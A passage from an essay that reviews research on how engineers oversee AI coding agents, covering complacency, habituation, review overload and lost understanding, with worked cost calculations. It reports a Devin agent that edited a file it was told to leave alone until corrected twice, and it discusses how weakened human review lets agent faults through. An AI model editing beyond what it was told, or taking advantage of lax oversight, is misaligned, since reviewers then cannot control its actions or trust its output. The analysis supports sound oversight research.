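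Users also chose their own mode, and those who approve commands by hand may do so because their work is riskier. The result is consistent with the experiment but adds little evidence.

### What developers do and what they want

Most of the careful code reviewers in the survey by Wu and colleagues still often approved some actions without close review. Among all respondents, the share who often did so ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. The researchers note that some of this is reasonable, because a familiar, low-risk command may not need a close look. But requiring approval or warnings before risky actions was the most common safeguard in the survey, reported by 63% of respondents, and it protects them only if they read what they approve.

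Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make respondents review more closely. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, also approved most types of action without close review more often than others did.

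A one-time survey can't show that awareness makes people careless, and it probably doesn't. But a warning email is unlikely to help much, especially since Mackworth's appeals to pay attention also had no effect. Respondents who gave their agents more autonomy did not make up for it by checking more closely, and in many comparisons they were more likely to approve actions without close review. This may partly reflect trust, which can grow as an agent proves reliable, even in someone who reads every prompt.

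Wu and colleagues also asked developers what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy. Of the 175 usable answers, 66% mentioned reliability, such as getting the work right and checking it, and 59% mentioned at least one of three other properties, which the researchers named after one respondent's wish for autonomy that is "bounded, observable and reversible". Bounded autonomy (34%) limits what the agent can reach and do. One developer wanted to set those limits "without having to supervise every action". Observable autonomy (35%) lets people see what the agent does and why, for instance in a log they can review later.

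"Reversible" means that people can limit or undo the damage from a mistake. Only 19% of the answers mentioned reversibility, the one property of the three that can repair the damage after someone has approved the wrong command.

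## Complacency and justified trust: why reviewers relax with reliable agents

Permission prompts look much alike, which makes them easy to tune out. Pull requests vary far more, so habituation is a less convincing explanation when reviewers approve them with little scrutiny. The reviewers may have found that the agent is usually right. Whether they are right to relax for that reason depends on how often the agent actually fails and how serious its failures are.

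Complacency means monitoring automation less closely than its actual failure rate and stakes warrant. Calibrated trust means relying on a system only as much as its reliability on the task at hand justifies. After months without a problem, an engineer might reasonably skim an agent's changes to page layouts, but skimming its payment code because of the same record would be complacent.

Automation bias is a related error in which people follow an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence themselves. Suppose a reviewer wonders what the refund code does when the payment provider is slow to reply, reads in the agent's summary that the code handles errors, and approves the PR. The reviewer was paying attention but accepted the summary instead of checking the code. Researchers usually treated complacency and automation bias as separate problems until *Complacency and bias in human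 use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed studies of both and explained them with a single model based on attention.

Complacency means checking less than the failure rate warrants, so evidence that people check less can't establish it by itself. Someone also has to measure the failure rate, which is much harder.

### Monitoring a machine while doing other work

According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, complacency occurs when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked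 for system malfunctions, and they had to notice any malfunctions the routine missed.

For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people with the variable one. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether the routine's reliability was constant or variable.

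Watching for a long time can't by itself explain this result, since people who only watched performed well. The participants with other work seem to have shifted their attention to where they thought it was needed. A routine that was consistently poor also counted as constant, so a steady record may encourage people to look away even if it isn't very good.

Engineers often delegate a task to an agent so they can do something else, and participants in the simulation became complacent when they had other tasks to do. The comparison is loose, though, because a participant could spot a malfunction by looking at the right part of the screen, while a reviewer has to understand the code. Reviewers can also choose when to read a PR, and one who sets aside an hour just for review is more like the participants who only monitored.

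### Seven months of reviews on GitHub

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of whether code reviewers relax over time. It uses AIDev, a collection of PRs that coding agents submitted to public projects on GitHub. The study covers the 400 people who reviewed at least ten agent PRs between January and July 2025. They wrote 11,429 reviews in total, with a median of 17 each.

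The researchers split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half to 36.8% in the later half. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change. The difference was larger between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
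| Approved the PR | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The approval rates look low because comments without a verdict also count as reviews. Someone who comments on a PR twice and then approves it has written three reviews, one of them an approval. So a 30% approval rate doesn't mean that reviewers rejected 70% of agents' work.

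To test whether reviewers had become more lenient towards everyone, the researchers collected 11,415 reviews of human-written PRs from the same projects. General leniency would have raised the approval rate for these PRs, but it fell from 37.8% of reviews in January to 29.1% in June. Reviewers approved agents' PRs less often than human-written ones in January (30.7% of reviews), but about ten percentage points more often by June, partly because the human rate had fallen.

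This comparison uses monthly totals and doesn't follow individual reviewers, so the mix of work could have changed too. If developers learned to give agents the simple, well-defined tasks and kept the awkward ones for themselves, approvals of agents' PRs would rise and approvals of human ones would fall, even if reviewers stayed equally strict. The typical agent PR did not get smaller over the period, but this is only weak evidence against this explanation because size doesn't reliably indicate difficulty.

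The researchers also looked at 108 people who had reviewed PRs from more than one agent. Where there was enough data, their approval rates rose by similar amounts for GitHub Copilot (9.8 points), Codex (9.4) and Cognition's Devin (8.7), which suggests that the reviewers changed, not that one product improved. The rate for Cursor fell by 10.3 points, but this is based on only ten reviewers. Among all 400 repeat reviewers, the increase was clear only for Copilot, and the data for the other three agents are also consistent with no change.

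A further analysis tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the calendar date, and found that approval rose with experience and hardly at all with the date. This evidence is weaker because experience and date increase together for every reviewer, and most people did so few reviews that the two effects are hard to tell apart.

### Whether reviewers inspected less

Human oversight has eroded only if reviewers are inspecting agents' code less and the code has not improved enough to justify less inspection.

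Yu and colleagues base their claim that inspection declined on the 22% fall in comments on specific lines. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those whose rate barely moved wrote about as many as before. They argue that reviewers who had rationally come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as deeply, so the drop in comments suggests habituation.

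This argument is weak. Better code gives a careful reviewer less to comment on, so comments would fall even if inspection didn't. The two measures also overlap. A review that only comments counts against the approval rate, so a reviewer who starts writing fewer of them will appear both to approve more and to comment less. Calibrated trust can also justify checking a reliable system less closely than an unreliable one.

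The time data are also inconclusive. The median time from the opening of a PR to a review grew from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 hours in the later half. Yu and colleagues suggest that PRs waited longer in a queue while reviewers spent less time reading them. That may be right, but GitHub doesn't record when a person starts to read, so the figure doesn't show how long reviewers spent reading.

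A follow-up with the same lead author makes reflexive approval seem less likely. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, examined about 10,000 comments by these reviewers and found that the comments had not become vaguer or more formulaic, contrary to the researchers' expectations. The average comment had 17.6 words in the first tenth of a person's reviews and 17.5 in the last. The share that asked a question, included code or called for some action went from 73% to 71%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Reviewers who had stopped reading might be expected to leave shorter and emptier comments. These reviewers may still have read some PRs closely and approved others unread, which would reduce the number of comments without changing their quality. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* also confirms the rise in approvals but describes it as small.

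Reviewers report being more cautious with AI-written code than with human-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners the same questions about human-written and AI-written PRs. About 65% said they trusted AI-written PRs less at first, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving them. If they still had doubts, 44% would block an AI-written PR, compared with 19% for a human-written one.

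These answers seem to conflict with the GitHub data, in which reviewers came to approve agents' PRs more readily. The two groups of people are different, and a reviewer could start out suspicious and relax after 50 good PRs. But reported distrust may also have little effect on what people do. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues that showed 385 developers code revisions labelled as human or AI work. The label had no clear effect on whether the developers accepted the revisions, but greater complexity made them accept more of the incorrect ones.

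Reviewers probably inspected agents' code somewhat less by the end of the period, but nobody has measured inspection directly, and the visible change is modest.

### Whether the code earned the extra approvals

Yu and colleagues did not measure whether the agents' code improved during those seven months, and they acknowledge that approving more of it would be rational if it did. All four agents they compared received updates during 2025. Other researchers have studied the quality of agents' code, but none has fully measured whether it improved over this period.

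*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) used the same collection of PRs over almost the same months and looked for signs that developers had reverted a merged change within 90 days. The revert rate was 11.5% for human changes, 6.1% for Codex, 12.5% for Copilot and 14.5% for Devin. The difference between Copilot and humans could easily be chance. Copilot and Devin had by far the most repeat reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate*, but their changes were no safer than human changes on this measure. If revert rates are a fair guide, reviewers had no obvious reason to approve these two agents' PRs more readily than human ones, as they were doing by June.

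Revert rates are a rough guide, however. Kraishan searched later changes to each PR's most heavily edited file for descriptions that looked like reverts, so some of the matches may have undone other people's work. The rates are also averages for the whole period, so they wouldn't show whether an agent was much worse than humans in January and better by July.

Measures that follow agents over time show little change. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, divided each project's period of agent use, up to November 2025, into four equal parts. The estimated chance that the project would merge an agent's PR stayed between 64% and 68%, with no reliable trend. Better code or laxer reviewers would normally raise that chance, so neither change was very large in these projects unless something offset it, such as harder tasks. Nearly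 two thirds of the PRs came from Codex, for which Yu and colleagues also found little change in approval. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also compared 2,275 merged agent PRs with as many human ones, and found that the agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs, or slightly less likely.

One example from Mazloomzadeh and colleagues could show either justified trust or complacency. In a project called *instructor*, Devin's early PR changed a file it should have left alone. The reviewer wrote, "Don't edit this file at all", and had to repeat the point before Devin undid the change. Much later, the same reviewer merged another of Devin's PRs with hardly any discussion after it had passed 13 of 15 automated checks. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues present this as people and agents adapting to each other, but merging the PR when two checks did not pass could also suggest complacency.

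Whether a project merges a PR depends on the reviewers as well as the code, so merging does not reliably indicate quality. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) draws the same conclusion from 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents. An automated code checker found that many of the fixes had introduced new problems, some severe.

A better test keeps the reviewers' standards fixed while the code changes. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, came closest to this. It asked maintainers, the people who run open-source projects, to judge agents' and humans' solutions to a standard set of programming problems without knowing which came from AI. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' solutions that passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their judgement. The adjustment matters because the maintainers accepted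 only 68% of the human solutions that the projects had adopted, as The Decoder reported.

Agents also improved about 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly when judged by maintainers than when scored by automatic tests, although METR is less certain of this trend. A forum post, *Are LLMs not getting better?*, goes further and argues that the share of solutions fit to merge did not clearly rise during 2025. One objection in the discussion is that METR tested a mix of flagship and cheaper models, which could hide a trend. METR also gave the agents no chance to respond to feedback, which they would have in an ordinary review.

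So the evidence is somewhat against a large improvement in early 2025, but it doesn't rule out one big enough to explain a seven-point rise in approvals. The claim that oversight eroded in these projects is plausible but unproven. The data are also weak evidence about today's reviewers, who work with much more capable agents and may have good reason to trust them more.

### Experienced users who approve more and interrupt more

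People can also change how they supervise an agent without supervising it less. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users by experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for experienced users. A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. In its view, oversight doesn't require people to approve every action as long as they can intervene when it matters.

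This is a reasonable way to supervise an agent, and it may sacrifice little, because testers blocked few dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts. People who had stopped caring would also be unlikely to interrupt more. But other explanations for the increase in interruptions are at least as good. Users who are asked to approve every action can object at the prompt, so turning prompts off leaves interruption as the only way to stop the agent. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that new users start with manual approval because it is the default.

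The reasons for interrupting were also mostly unrelated to danger. In 32% of a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% they stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, they already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If experienced users had the same mix of reasons, they stopped the agent to inform or correct it in about three turns out of 100. The data don't show how often the agent needed correcting, so they can't show whether people intervened at the right moments.

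Unlike the GitHub data, one result from Anthropic includes measures of both supervision and quality. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on its employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Justified trust would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak because Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and an AI model may miss the same faults when judging as when coding.

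### What a review is worth

Even a perfectly informed engineer wouldn't review everything. Suppose that 2% of an agent's changes contain a fault that would cost the company $2,000. A reviewer catches 40% of these faults, which is about the share that participants fixed in the experiment with silent defects. The expected saving from one review is the chance of a fault, times the catch rate, times the loss:

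0.02 × 0.40 × $2,000 = $16

If the review takes 15 minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, it costs $25. The company then loses $9 on average each time it does the review, so skipping it is not complacent. If the fault would cost $20,000, the same review is worth $160. The review breaks even when the fault would cost $3,125.

Stakes also determine how thorough a review should be. Suppose that spending 30 minutes instead of 15 doubles the catch rate to 80%. At a loss of $2,000, the longer review saves $32 but costs $50, so it loses more money than the short one. At $20,000, it saves $320, for a net gain of $270 after the engineer's time, compared with $135 for the short review. A team that gives every PR the same quick look will waste time on harmless changes and review dangerous ones too lightly.

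The calculation leaves out some drawbacks and benefits of review. Reviewers sometimes object to sound code, which wastes time, and the faults they catch still take work to fix. But they also learn the code as they read it. The engineer who decides whether to review may also weigh the decision differently from the company, because review is certain to take 15 minutes of a busy day, while the loss from a missed fault may fall on customers or on another team months later.

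Averages can also mislead. An average loss of $2,000 per fault could mean that 99 faults in 100 cost nothing and the other costs $200,000. If 2% of changes contain faults, a $200,000 fault would occur about once in every 5,000 changes. An engineer who approves 1,000 changes a year could work for several years without seeing one, and would naturally conclude that reviews catch only trivial faults.

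### How weak review hides its own failure

The fault rate is the number in this calculation that engineers are least likely to know. They usually judge an agent by the faults they find, and how many they find depends on how hard they look.

Suppose that 20 of an agent's next 1,000 changes are faulty. Reviewers who catch 40% of faulty changes find eight. If they grow careless and catch only 10%, they find two, and the agent seems four times as reliable to them although it hasn't changed. Reviewers who still caught 40% would also find two if the agent had improved and only five of the 1,000 changes were faulty.

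| | Faulty changes in 1,000 | Catch rate | Faults found | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewers | 20 | 40% | 8 | 12 |
| Careless reviewers, same agent | 20 | 10% | 2 | 18 |
| Careful reviewers, better agent | 5 | 40% | 2 | 3 |

The mistake can reinforce itself. Careless reviewers who find two faults in 1,000 changes may take 0.2% as the agent's true fault rate. If they also believe they catch 40% of faults, they will value a review at only $16 even when a fault would cost $20,000. Given what they have seen, they may reasonably decide to stop reviewing, although a careful review would be worth $160.

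*Habituation at the Gate* has the same ambiguity on a larger scale. Careless reviewers and better agents would both lead to more approvals and fewer comments. Kraishan's revert rates have a milder form of the problem, because developers revert a change only when somebody notices a fault in it.

Careless reviewers let through 18 faults, while careful reviewers with a better agent let through three, so a team could eventually tell the two cases apart by counting the faults that reach customers and tracing each one to the PR that introduced it. But this takes months, and the count would miss a double refund that no customer reports. The team would get an answer sooner by planting known faults among the changes.

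## Overload: more code than reviewers can read

A conscientious reviewer can miss as many faults as a careless one if code arrives faster than anyone can read it. Suppose, as before, that 20 of an agent's 1,000 changes are faulty, and that a reviewer who reads a change properly has a 40% chance of catching its fault. If the reviewer has time for only 250 changes and picks them at random, the catch rate across all 1,000 is the share read times the catch rate for those:

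0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10

The reviewer finds two of the 20 faults, no more than the careless reviewers who glanced at everything. But overload and inattention need different remedies, because a more eye-catching warning does nothing for a reviewer who is already paying attention, and a lighter workload may not help one who has stopped. In practice the two problems overlap, since a reviewer with a long queue is tempted to skim.

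### How fast people can review code

The most familiar figures for reviewing speed are 20 years old and come from a company that sold review software. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarizes the study behind them, which ended in May 2006. For ten months, 50 developers at Cisco reviewed every change to the company's conferencing product before it entered the shared code. They used a tool made by SmartBear, and SmartBear analyzed the data from 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. SmartBear later used the study as advertising, featuring it on a page where a Cisco team calls the tool "the best product out there".

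Reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines once a review covered more than 200 lines. The study recommended reading at most 400 lines at a time, going no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. It concluded that anyone going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably wasn't looking at the code. A blog post on mikeconley.ca quotes the study's finding that reviewers who exceeded 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases.

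These limits are less exact than they look. Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so the study could not calculate what share of them reviewers caught. Long changes may have fewer defects per line to begin with, for instance if they contain a lot of repetitive code. Describing a defect also takes time, so slow reviews would turn up more defects per line even if reading slowly did not help reviewers find them. The one-hour limit comes partly from dividing 400 lines by 400 lines an hour.

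In about 15% of the reviews in the Cisco data, programmers had added notes to guide the reviewer, and these reviews found hardly any defects. The programmers may have caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes may have stopped reviewers from thinking. The analysts read 300 of these reviews and favoured the first explanation, which would mean there were fewer defects left to find, because reviewers often disputed the notes and considered effects elsewhere in the code.

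Even so, reading speed probably makes some difference, and 400 lines an hour is a reasonable figure for a rough calculation.

### A week's code in hours

Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people who build AI agents for software engineering, most of whom also use such agents in their own work. One said that a week's changes used to contain a few hundred lines but now came to "10K or 20K lines". There was "really no way to read it", and people had "started to give up". At 400 lines an hour, the reading time is:

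10,000 ÷ 400 = 25 hours

20,000 ÷ 400 = 50 hours

A few hundred lines would have taken about an hour to review. Reading faster doesn't solve the problem, because even at 1,000 lines an hour, 10,000 to 20,000 lines would take 10 to 20 hours.

Most engineers have much less time than that for review. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed developers at a large multinational software company, and the median respondent spent six to ten hours a week reviewing. Ten hours is enough for 4,000 lines, which is 40% of the smaller weekly total and 20% of the larger one. Another of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees had submitted more than 100,000 lines in six months without writing any by hand. That is about 3,800 lines a week, and reading them would take nearly all of a colleague's ten hours.

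These are recollections from people who build agents for a living and probably use them more than most. Some lines, such as those in automatically generated files, also need little attention. But agents can give reviewers more code to read than necessary. One interviewee found the same 1,000 lines in two places because the agent had not removed its old version, so readers had to understand both.

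*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which analyzes what practitioners write about review, quotes one who thinks line-by-line review "does not scale" when agents produce thousands of lines an hour. If an agent writes 4,000 lines in an hour, a reviewer who reads 400 lines an hour needs ten hours to read them, so even a diligent reviewer will fall behind.

### A company that set out to double its output

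He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a mid-sized software company as this gap opened. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double the PRs they merged each month within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. The researchers analyzed 196,212 PRs and the tool records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

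The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 PRs a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, about 90% of PRs carried the company's label for AI-written work. The total number of PRs grew 3.1 times, partly because more people were contributing, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the average reviewer had about twice as many PRs to handle. The median PR also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the number of lines per reviewer almost certainly more than doubled.

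The share of PRs that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%, overtaking human review within months of the announcement. Human reviews also became less likely to include written comments. The share of PRs with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that humans only approved, without commenting, stayed at roughly half.

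The total number of PRs more than tripled, so these percentages alone don't show how the amount of work changed. The table applies them to a company that starts with 1,000 PRs and ends with 3,100.

| Human review received | PRs at the start | PRs at the end | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 390 | 650 | 1.7 times |
| Silent approval only | 500 | 1,460 | 2.9 times |
| None | 110 | 990 | 9 times |
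| Total | 1,000 | 3,100 | 3.1 times |

People wrote more commented reviews in total than before, but there were 1.5 times as many reviewers. Each reviewer wrote about the same number of commented reviews as before and gave roughly twice as many approvals without comments. The researchers found the same pattern for the median reviewer, who kept writing about three commented reviews a month. One would expect this if reviewers had a fixed amount of time for careful reading and cleared the rest of the queue however they could.

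A silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the code, since a good change may need no comment. Late in the period, the company also chose to send some PRs through AI review and automatic approval instead of human review.

Overload fits these data better than complacency about agents. If reviewers had relaxed because they trusted agents, AI-written PRs should have received less attention than other PRs. He and colleagues compared PRs by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size. After the June announcement, AI-written PRs were just as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. However, the company's label may have covered some kinds of change more than others, and reviewers could have relaxed about everyone's code at once.

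Waiting times also suggest a queue. Before the volume rose sharply, the slowest tenth of PRs with a commented review took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Waiting times across all PRs recovered much more, but mainly because fewer PRs went through careful human review.

All this makes overload the most likely explanation, but He and colleagues didn't record how long reviewers spent reading or how much time they had. The median reviewer did three commented reviews a month, which is not an overwhelming load. A few people did far more reviews than everyone else, and they may have been under most of the strain. The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI, and its target rewarded merged PRs, which gave everyone a reason to approve quickly.

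### What a flat revert rate can hide

The available measures don't show that the company's software got noticeably worse, despite so much less human review. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of PRs at the end of the period than at the start. The researchers also found that in the one or two weeks after merging an AI-written PR, authors were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

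This is evidence against the most alarming predictions. If human reviewers had been stopping many obvious, serious faults, reverts should have risen sharply when the share of PRs without human review nearly tripled. The result is less surprising given Bacchelli and Bird's finding that few review comments concerned defects even before agents. Automated reviewers may also have caught some faults that people would have found.

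But a moderate loss would be hard to see in the revert rate. Suppose that 2% of changes are faulty and that human review catches 40% of the faults. The share of PRs without human review rose by 21 percentage points, from 11% to 32%. If the automated reviewers made up for none of the loss, the extra faults that got through would be:

0.02 × 0.40 × 0.21 = 0.0017

That is 17 extra faulty changes in every 10,000. Even if developers reverted all of them, the revert rate would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points, which ordinary monthly variation could hide. A company that merges 10,000 PRs a month would still ship 17 more faults to its live product each month, and one of them could be the double refund.

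Developers may not revert a faulty change. If customers complain about double refunds six weeks after the merge, an engineer will probably write a fix instead, because other code will depend on the refund feature by then. The revert rate would not count that fix, and neither would the check on follow-up fixes, which covered only two weeks and only fixes by the original author. Neither measure would detect a security hole that nobody has found yet, or code that works but is hard to change. He and colleagues acknowledge most of these gaps and conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop.

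Less reassuringly, they also estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, developers produced 1.8 times as many PRs as they otherwise would have, 2.1 times as many new features and 2.6 times as many bug fixes. The additional fixes could be for old problems that developers finally had time to address, which would be good news, or for new AI-written code. The data don't show which.

### Why checking is tiring

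A reviewer who has enough time to read the code may still lack the energy. Fan, Liu, Pan and Zhang studied this in an experiment presented at CHI 2026, a conference on how people use computers. According to CHI 2026 map's *When Help Hurts*, a review of their paper, 60 participants completed three Python tasks. The experiment compared working without AI to working with three kinds of assistant: one that made suggestions in the code, one that worked through chat, and one that asked for information in a structured form. All three assistants used the same AI model, so any difference between them came from the interface.

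With the assistants, participants reported a lower workload, finished faster and wrote more correct code. But their stress and fatigue grew from task to task, and checking the AI's output explained part of the increase. To estimate how much checking people had to do, the researchers measured failed runs, the time before the code first ran, how much code people rewrote, and how often they paused or switched between activities. They combined these measures into one score, which they call verification load.

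The score is useful because it is based on what people did rather than how they felt. Its link with fatigue is harder to interpret because tired programmers also pause more and make more mistakes, so fatigue may also affect the score. The tasks were short, and nearly all the data came from a single session. An engineer who checks an agent's work every day may learn to do it with less effort, or may get steadily more tired.

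*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help increased workload when people had to understand existing code, whatever the code's size or their level of experience. The paper attributes this to people having to work out what the code does while also comparing the AI's explanation with their own understanding. Participants who knew the programming language well read more efficiently without AI, but using AI required as much extra attention from them as from everyone else.

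The two experiments found different effects on workload, probably because the assistants did different jobs. An assistant that writes code saves the programmer a lot of effort, which can outweigh the effort of checking it. Someone who only has to understand code gets no such saving, and a colleague reviewing another engineer's PR is closer to that situation.

### Reviews that reviewers know are too shallow

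Surveys can help separate overload from complacency, because overloaded reviewers know they are missing something. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers, most of them with very heavy review loads, and then collected 2,590 survey responses in July and August 2026. Among respondents who had worked as developers before AI-assisted coding, 56% said it had become harder to keep up with the volume and pace of reviews, and 22% said it had become easier.

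Respondents also rated how often they ran into particular problems and whether these had become more or less common since AI-assisted coding began.

| Problem | Happens at least half the time | More common now | Less common now |
|---|---|---|---|
| A PR was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
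| A PR merged before the reviewer could look at it | 15% | 19% | 14% |

The third row is the most informative. More than a third of these reviewers said they regularly did less than they thought they should, whereas a complacent reviewer would be satisfied with a quick look. Their answers are somewhat credible, because participants in the experiment with silent defects tended to rate their own thoroughness lower than usual when they missed one. In the last row, the difference between "more" and "less" is small enough to be chance.

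Some of the pressure came from colleagues and managers. One interviewee complained that code authors "want an approval, they don't want a review", and another said that leaders didn't factor the time for code review into anything. Someone else said that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs". In the survey, 56% of respondents found review more mentally draining than before, and 53% had less patience and focus for it. These reviewers began with too much to read, and the overload may now be making them less willing to read it attentively.

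The survey is probably right about the direction of change at this company, but the exact percentages may be off. Only about 9% of the people invited took part, and those who were fed up with reviewing may have been more likely to respond. The comparisons with the past also rely on memory.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports similar answers from a broader group of 239 practitioners in 31 countries, apparently the same people who said they trusted AI-written PRs less at first. 78% said they had more PRs to review since AI-written PRs became common in their projects, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant.

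These reviewers were more likely to postpone or reject an AI-written PR if it arrived without a clear reason for the change, evidence that someone had tested it, or a person who would answer for it later. Rahman and colleagues point out that when an author leaves these things out, the reviewer has to supply them. Such a PR takes longer to review than its length suggests, so 400 lines an hour may be too optimistic for code that nobody can explain. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 49% said that authors who couldn't explain or justify a change had become more common, and 26% said they had become less common.

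Setting such a PR aside can be a sensible way to ration review time, and it keeps unexamined code out of the product while the PR waits. Approving it to shorten the queue also takes about a minute, but it lets the unexamined code into the product.

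## Loss of understanding: when reviewers can no longer judge the code

A reviewer with enough time and full attention can still approve the double refund if they don't know enough to see the mistake. Engineers used to pick up most of that knowledge by writing code, running it and fixing what broke. Coding agents now do much of this work, so the engineers who review it get less of the practice that would make them good reviewers.

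### The ironies of automation

Long before coding agents, Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in *Ironies of Automation*, using industrial plants where a computer controls the process and a human operator stands by. Bainbridge argues that designers may regard operators as unreliable and automate everything they can. This leaves the operator to do the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, watch the automatic system, and take over when it fails.

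Taking over requires skill, and skills fade when people don't use them. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few adjustments, but after a long spell of only watching, they may overshoot and have to keep correcting, as a beginner does. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. Operators develop this knowledge by trying things and seeing what happens, so classroom lessons alone can't provide it.

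Yet the operator has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal running does, and the operator has had less practice. The operator also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. Manual operators might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this, but nobody can do that before a sudden failure.

If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator monitoring it cannot check each decision and can only judge whether it seems acceptable. The developer who shipped a feature in an unfamiliar language was in much the same position.

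People become less able to notice and handle a failure after automation has been doing the work, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris tested it in 1995 with a navigation task in which people had help from an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions. When the system failed, people who had relied on more automation took longer to decide and understood the situation less well. Keeping more control over the decisions reduced the loss. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from actively working things out to passively following along.

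The comparison with software has limits. Bainbridge wrote largely about emergencies that leave an operator seconds or minutes to act, and concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they have time. A code reviewer can usually stop, run the code and look things up. Being slow and out of practice matters more during an outage, or for pilots, whose manual skills can deteriorate when the autopilot does most of the flying.

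Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would have no chance to acquire. This worry applies directly to software, because today's senior engineers also learned their trade before agents existed.

### Two kinds of knowledge

Discussions of lost understanding often combine the loss of general programming skill with the separate loss of knowledge about a particular codebase, meaning all the code that makes up a product.

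A reviewer needs both general skill and knowledge of the codebase to catch the double refund. They need general skill to know that a request can succeed even when the reply is late, so sending it again may repeat the payment. They also need to know that this billing service resends requests automatically. An excellent programmer who has never seen the billing service might assume that it doesn't. General skill takes longer to build, often years, but engineers keep it when they change jobs. A team can quickly lose its knowledge of a codebase if the person who has it resigns.

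In *Comprehension Debt*, Osmani (2026) defines the term as the growing gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it anyone really understands. The computer scientist Margaret-Anne Storey calls this cognitive debt. Both names play on "technical debt", the software term for shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. Osmani argues that engineers notice technical debt through slow builds and tangled code, while comprehension debt grows unnoticed because the tests pass and the team merges more PRs than ever.

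Osmani's main illustration comes from Storey, who described a student team that by its seventh week could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. Nobody on the team could explain why they had designed the system that way or how its parts were supposed to fit together. The story is believable, but it covers only one team, and programmers were losing track of their own code long before AI. The experimental evidence Osmani cites is a trial of people learning a new programming tool, which has more to do with general skill than with understanding a particular codebase.

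### Learning a new tool with AI help

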